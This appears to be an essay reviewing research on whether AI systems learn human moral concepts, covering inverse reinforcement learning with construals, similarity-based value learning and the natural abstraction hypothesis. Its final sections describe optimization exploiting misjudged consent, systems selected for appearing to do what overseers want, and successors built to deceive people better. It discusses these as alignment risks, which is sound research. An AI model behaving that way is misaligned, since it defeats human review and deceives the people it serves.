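Nobody appears to have tested people and models on both broad and narrow moral distinctions in the same study. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) comes close, but it compares models with one another, and its labels aren't moral judgments. Three models labelled 10,600 messages from conversations about donating to charity. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.66 to 0.75 for separating persuasion from managing the conversation, 0.44 to 0.62 for broad categories of strategy, and 0.38 to 0.54 for 41 specific strategies. No study has measured how well people agree on those 41 strategies, so agreement between people might fall just as much.

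The original scenarios used by Schröder and colleagues allow a rough comparison between GPT-4o-mini and people. The model separated the good acts from the bad ones without a mistake. Its average ratings correlated with people's at about 0.6 within the 14 bad acts, but at about −0.1 within the 16 good acts, which is no agreement. This fits the idea that agreement falls as moral distinctions get finer. But each group has few acts, and the model gave nearly all the good ones close to the highest rating, which left little room to rank them.

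The changed scenarios don't fit it as well. Replacing a neighbour with a mosquito crosses one of the broadest moral boundaries, but GPT-4o-mini's rating moved by only 0.19 points, while people's moved by 3.58. Cats and rats are much more alike, yet replacing one with the other moved the model's rating by 2.37 points, more than half of the human shift of 4.02. Two examples are weak evidence, and the mosquito sentence is the stranger of the two. A proper test would need many pairs of scenarios, covering both broad and narrow distinctions, in equally ordinary wording.

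## What would a mismatch do to a system meant to act on human values?

A system has to learn people's values before it can act on them. In one common method, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what people do and infers the goals that would make their actions sensible. Rane and colleagues (2023) studied how this goes wrong when the observer wrongly assumes that people see a distinction.

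They imagine a person standing in a bike lane while she waits to cross a busy road. If she hasn't noticed that the lane is separate from the sidewalk, she is just waiting. An observer that assumes she has noticed might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Similarly, a forager who can't tell a destroying angel from a button mushroom might pick the deadly one. An observer that takes her for an expert would infer that she wants to eat poison.

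### Alice and the bakery

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a coffee and would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could get there by walking through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer that assumes she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

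The usual method relies on Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

R stands for what the person wants, and ζ for the actions the observer has seen. For each possible R, the observer works out how likely those actions would be if the person wanted R and understood the situation correctly. Rane and colleagues drop the assumption that she understood it correctly. People often plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that leaves some details out. The observer should therefore infer the person's wants and her construal together:

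P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Here T̃ is the construal, meaning what the person expects each action to lead to.

To see the difference, suppose that Alice makes three trips in three neighbourhoods, each with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. In the first neighbourhood the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two it is in a closed courtyard, and she has fast food. If she thinks she can reach both places, she goes to her favourite nine times out of ten. If she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one. The table shows how likely her three trips are in each case:

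| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Suppose two observers watch Alice make the same trips. One assumes she knows about the buildings, so it compares only the two "yes" rows and gives a probability of 0.009 / 0.09, or 10 per cent, that she prefers the bakery. The other starts by treating all four cases as equally likely and gets 0.909 / 1.09, or about 83 per cent.

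Rane and colleagues tested the two methods on simulated people who walked through mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but people could pass through the light-blue squares in some of them. Some of the simulated people understood this, and others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a person who preferred pink but missed the passages reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The usual method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When people understood the passages, the two methods did equally well.

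The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 human participants. For each walker, participants judged whether the walker knew about the passages and whether they preferred pink to yellow. These are the shares who got the preference right:

| Walker | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the passages | 99% | 98% |
| Misses the passages | 70% | 98% |

Most people judged the hardest case correctly, but 30 per cent made the same mistake as the usual method, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants' judgments of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's. However, each correlation uses only four averages, and the hardest case accounts for most of the difference. The instructions also warned participants that walkers might not notice the passages and might therefore think a goal was out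 of reach. The study therefore shows that most people can take construals into account after a hint, but it does not show whether they would without one.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but doesn't know that this building is unlocked. Most of the real-life cases that Rane and colleagues mention also involve missing facts. For example, some people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. The mathematics treats not knowing a fact and lacking a concept the same way, because either can change what a person expects an action to do.

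A later paper by Rane and colleagues has a clearer example of a difference in concepts. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair. If a child insists on filling both glasses to the same height, an observer with the adult's concept of volume might infer that the child doesn't want equal shares.

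In all these cases the person misses a distinction that the observer draws. Premise 1 is mostly about the reverse case, where a model misses a distinction that people draw. Suppose an employee agrees to work at the weekend after her boss hints that she could lose her job. An observer that can't tell consent from compliance may infer that she likes working at weekends.

Joint inference doesn't solve this problem, because an observer can consider only the construals it can represent. In the maze study, the researchers built into the joint method the possibility that people might overlook the light-blue passages. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that such a simple list of construals wouldn't be enough.

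### How much could the observer lose?

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage, which they take from earlier work by Luca Viano and colleagues:

loss ≤ [γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²] × d

The loss is the difference in total reward between acting on an inference that includes construals and acting on one that doesn't. R_max is the largest reward available in one step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before it. The mismatch d is the largest gap, for any action, between the true probabilities of its outcomes and the probabilities the person expects, added up over all possible outcomes. If a door always opens and the person thinks it opens 95 per cent of the time, d is 0.1, because she gives 0.05 too little probability to the door opening and 0.05 too much to it staying shut.

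With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the limit on the lost return is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The greatest possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a mismatch of five percentage points could reduce the return by up to 90 per cent of that maximum. The limit is this high because the formula divides by 1 − γ twice, once because a mistake can happen at any step and once because each mistake can lower the reward at every later step.

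The result depends heavily on how far ahead the task looks:

| γ | Greatest possible return | Limit on the loss when d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 990 |

An upper bound like this can prove that a mismatch is fairly harmless. In the first row, the observer can't lose more than a tenth of the greatest possible return. But a high bound doesn't prove that there is any loss. If the bakery is on the street, it makes no difference whether Alice knows about unlocked buildings. And if rewards can't be negative, the bound of 990 in the last row is uninformative, because the loss can't exceed the greatest possible return of 100.

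The bound is just as uninformative about the mazes. Somebody who mistakes a passage for a wall is completely wrong about what happens when she walks into it, so d is 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 180, but the greatest possible return is 10. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that the loss can reach it, but that can't be true for mismatches this large. Their evidence that ignoring construals leads to wrong inferences is the maze experiment, and the bound adds little to it.

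### Learning values from feedback

Systems can also learn values by acting and receiving feedback. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether systems learn better this way when they judge similarity as people do. They imagine a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. It should learn to avoid stealing candy and other acts that people consider similar. If it groups acts differently from people, it may learn the wrong lesson.

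They first worked this out mathematically. Suppose the robot knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two acts and has to predict the rating of a new one. In the simplest case its prediction is

ŷ = g × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where g is the similarity of the new act to each known act, and p is the similarity of the known acts to each other. Say the known acts have ratings of −2 and −3, g is 0.6 and p is 0.5. The prediction is then −2. If the robot underestimates g by 0.3, it predicts −1 and considers the new act only half as bad. If it underestimates p by the same amount, it predicts −2.5. So it matters more that the robot relates new acts to familiar ones as people do than that it compares the familiar ones with each other correctly.

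The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the acts on morality and other values and judged how similar the acts were. Wynn and colleagues also obtained similarity judgments from about 20 language models. They gave each model's judgments to a simple learning program, which chose acts and received the human ratings as rewards. After 1,000 rounds with 25 of the acts, the program chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

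For morality, the correlations between how human-like the similarities were and how well the program did were these:

| Measure | While learning | With new acts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Number of bad acts chosen | 0.14 | −0.69 |

Human-like similarities clearly helped with new acts. The similarities between new and familiar acts mattered most, as the mathematics predicted. They correlated at 0.77 with the reward for new acts, compared with 0.50 for the similarities among familiar acts. But the programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad acts while learning. This goes against the paper's general claim that human-like representations make learning safer, although the result for social status did support it.

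To check whether human-like similarities help with every task, Wynn and colleagues also tried using the number of characters in a description as the reward. Human-like similarities were not the best choice for that task. The researchers also shifted each model's similarities step by step towards people's, somewhat as AligNet does for images, and every model's performance improved.

In a separate simulation, the researchers gave programs similarities with varying amounts of error. Below a certain level of accuracy, programs that used the similarities did worse than a method that ignored similarity, so a bad enough set of concepts can be worse than none. But the researchers had calculated these similarities from the moral scores that the programs had to learn. Errors in the similarities were therefore also errors about morality, so it was almost inevitable that programs with less accurate similarities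 would learn the scores less well.

The effect nearly disappeared when language models chose the acts themselves. Across nine chatbots from 2024 or earlier, having more human-like similarities had a correlation of only 0.1 with reward and −0.16 with the number of bad acts. The chatbots had already learned a lot about human morality and the task was easy, so most averaged less than one bad act and had little room to improve.

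These experiments also score all pairs of acts together, so they don't show whether programs benefited from getting broad differences right or fine ones. They support the idea that concepts matter for values, but they don't support premise 2.

### Would an AI arrive at our concepts anyway?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and different minds settle on the same concepts, large mismatches should be rare. According to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, this could make alignment dramatically simpler.

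John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, applied it to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree don't help you predict the rest of the forest.
2. A natural abstraction, such as "tree", keeps the information that does make a difference and drops the rest.
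3. No real system can keep track of every molecule, so systems that predict well will use natural abstractions.
4. "Human" is a natural abstraction too, and people have values much as trees have branching patterns.
5. So a system that learns to predict the world will probably have a simple internal representation of human values.

Wentworth supports step 3 by pointing out that many networks trained only to predict have a neuron or direction that responds to trees. He put the probability of the conclusion at about 70 per cent. He later explained that he meant the conclusion to be about the things people care about, and raised his estimate to at least 85 per cent. He was less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction.

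A system can represent human values without acting on them, though. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain all the information about her values, but you couldn't easily pick them out and use them as a goal. Wentworth hopes that a system trained on feedback would use the representation of values it already has, because doing so is an easy way to predict what people will approve of. But feedback is only a proxy for what people value. If the raters can't tell persuasion from manipulation, a system that learns exactly how they rate will learn that manipulation is fine.

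The feedback would therefore have to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' mistakes. Wentworth admits that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent for this stage and about 10 per cent for the whole path.

### Are fine concepts less natural than broad ones?

In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together. This would explain how people can learn what a word means from a few examples. On his view, some people distinguish more kinds of snow than others do, but everyone who has the concept of a particular kind has the same concept. If he is right, a model might lack a fine concept altogether but wouldn't have a slightly wrong version of it.

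That is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence about people. Marti and colleagues found many variants of even common concepts, and people also hold competing definitions of lying. Each variant may be a separate natural abstraction, but then knowing that a model has some natural concept of lying doesn't tell you which one it has.

A commenter in the same discussion doubts that the hypothesis works as well for "justice" as for "tree". The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably depends a lot on human instincts, which come from a long and accidental evolutionary history. The commenter also suggests a partial answer, which Wentworth agrees with. If influential beings use a concept, it affects the world, so predicting the world requires learning it. For example, people's ideas about justice shape courts and contracts, so even an AI without our instincts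 would have a reason to learn those ideas.

*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis more broadly. It argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. To illustrate the effect of goals, it describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the centre black and the rim white. The first player will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "rim".

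One commenter replies that these players are too limited to test the hypothesis. A mind that could pursue many different goals would need nearly all the natural abstractions in its surroundings, while a simple one would need only a few. If highly capable systems with different goals still didn't converge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Another commenter suggests putting both players on the same board, so that each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

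The second reply fits an AI's position among people, but the players still don't share a goal. Each understands what the other means by "rim" or "top half" and uses that knowledge to win.

Research on how far networks converge doesn't settle the dispute, because it compares models with one another and not with people.

### Yudkowsky and Steiner

In a reply to Wentworth in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he expects an AI to share some human concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, such as "electron". He expects less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and still less on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His reply suggests that researchers should look for disagreement in these last two kinds of concept rather than in fine categories.

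Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". What is easy for you to understand depends on how your mind works, and an AI might have no such concept, or several different ones in its place. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

If he is right, the width of a category is a poor guide to where models and people will disagree. A model could match people quite closely on "beagle", a narrow category, because it is mostly about the animals. It could have more trouble with "appealing", which is very broad, because that depends on who finds the thing appealing. Consent could be difficult for the same reason, since whether somebody agreed freely depends partly on how the situation seemed to them.

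Wentworth later accepted that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. He thinks it might still learn the human concept to predict humans, and that people could use that concept even if the AI doesn't care about it. He also wants to use early powerful AI mainly for science and engineering, which should need few reflective concepts. Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether today's training methods can reliably direct an AI towards any goal its builders choose, even if it has the right concept.

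Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks there may be too many natural concepts. People describe one another in many ways and use the words "human values" for several different things. If one of these is a natural abstraction, the others probably are too. An AI could then learn a natural concept of human values other than the one its builders meant, so the builders would need carefully chosen examples to rule out the alternatives.

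One answer to Steiner is that some abstractions are more natural than others. The most natural concept of human values may be the core that all the versions share, and a system would be most likely to learn this core. On this view, it would also be safe for a powerful system to pursue it.

The claim about safety is hard to accept without further argument, because a common core leaves out whatever the versions disagree about. Suppose every version of honesty condemns outright lies, but only some condemn misleading truths. A system that followed the common core would avoid lying but could still mislead people with true statements. Relying on the common core may work for broad values on which nearly everyone agrees, but it is weakest for disputed fine distinctions.

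### When a mismatch is harmless, and when it grows

Many mismatches do little harm because the stakes are low and a person can correct them. If a photo album files a beagle under foxhounds, its owner can move the picture. If an assistant keeps sending Alice to fast-food restaurants, she can tell it she prefers the bakery. Rane and colleagues point out that people also refine their shared concepts through conversation. You may think of a sweet red apple and your friend of a sour green one, but you can still talk about apples without trouble.

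A system can also ask before it acts. Rane and colleagues describe a surgeon who unknowingly leaves a tool inside a patient. A medical assistant that assumes everything the surgeon does is intentional would stay silent. It could avoid this mistake by asking whether the tool is supposed to be there, without first working out what the surgeon has noticed.

A single error can be fatal, and correcting the system afterwards doesn't help the victim. The later paper by Rane and colleagues mentions a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of crossing a street anywhere but at a crosswalk.

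Hard optimization, or searching through very many options for the one that scores highest, can make a rare error likely. Imagine a system that looks for the plan that gets the most people to consent to something. It judges 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly. In the remaining one, people only comply under pressure, but the system counts this as consent and scores the plan higher than any plan that gets real consent. The system will choose such a plan if its search finds one, and the chance of finding at least one among n plans is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

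A person who reviews each plan before the system carries it out reduces the risk. If she catches nine out of ten bad plans and the system then offers its next best, the chance that a bad plan gets through is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Plans searched | Bad plan chosen, no review | Bad plan chosen, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

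The system's concept of consent is equally accurate in every row. Its errors become more dangerous only because it searches further, and searching ten times as far cancels out the benefit of the review.

Searching more plans makes the system more likely to choose a misjudged one only if the misjudged plans score unusually well. If they scored no better than the others, the system would choose one about once in 1,000 times, however many plans it searched. Optimization is therefore unlikely to turn a confusion between beagles and foxhounds into a disaster, unless something makes plans involving the mislabelled dogs score higher. Confusing compliance with consent is more worrying, because pressure can be an easy way to get people to say yes.

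The table also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at spotting every bad plan. But the bad plans that score highest may be the ones that look most like real consent, and she may miss most of them. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth expects this to be the main way his hopeful path fails. If people repeatedly try systems and keep those that seem to work, they may end up with one that is good at appearing to do what they want.

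Such errors could also grow from one system to the next. Wentworth warns that a system that tries to look helpful would design a successor even better at deceiving people. He thinks a system with a basically correct model of human values would be much safer, because its successors would have no such error to amplify. But people could not be sure which of the two they had built.
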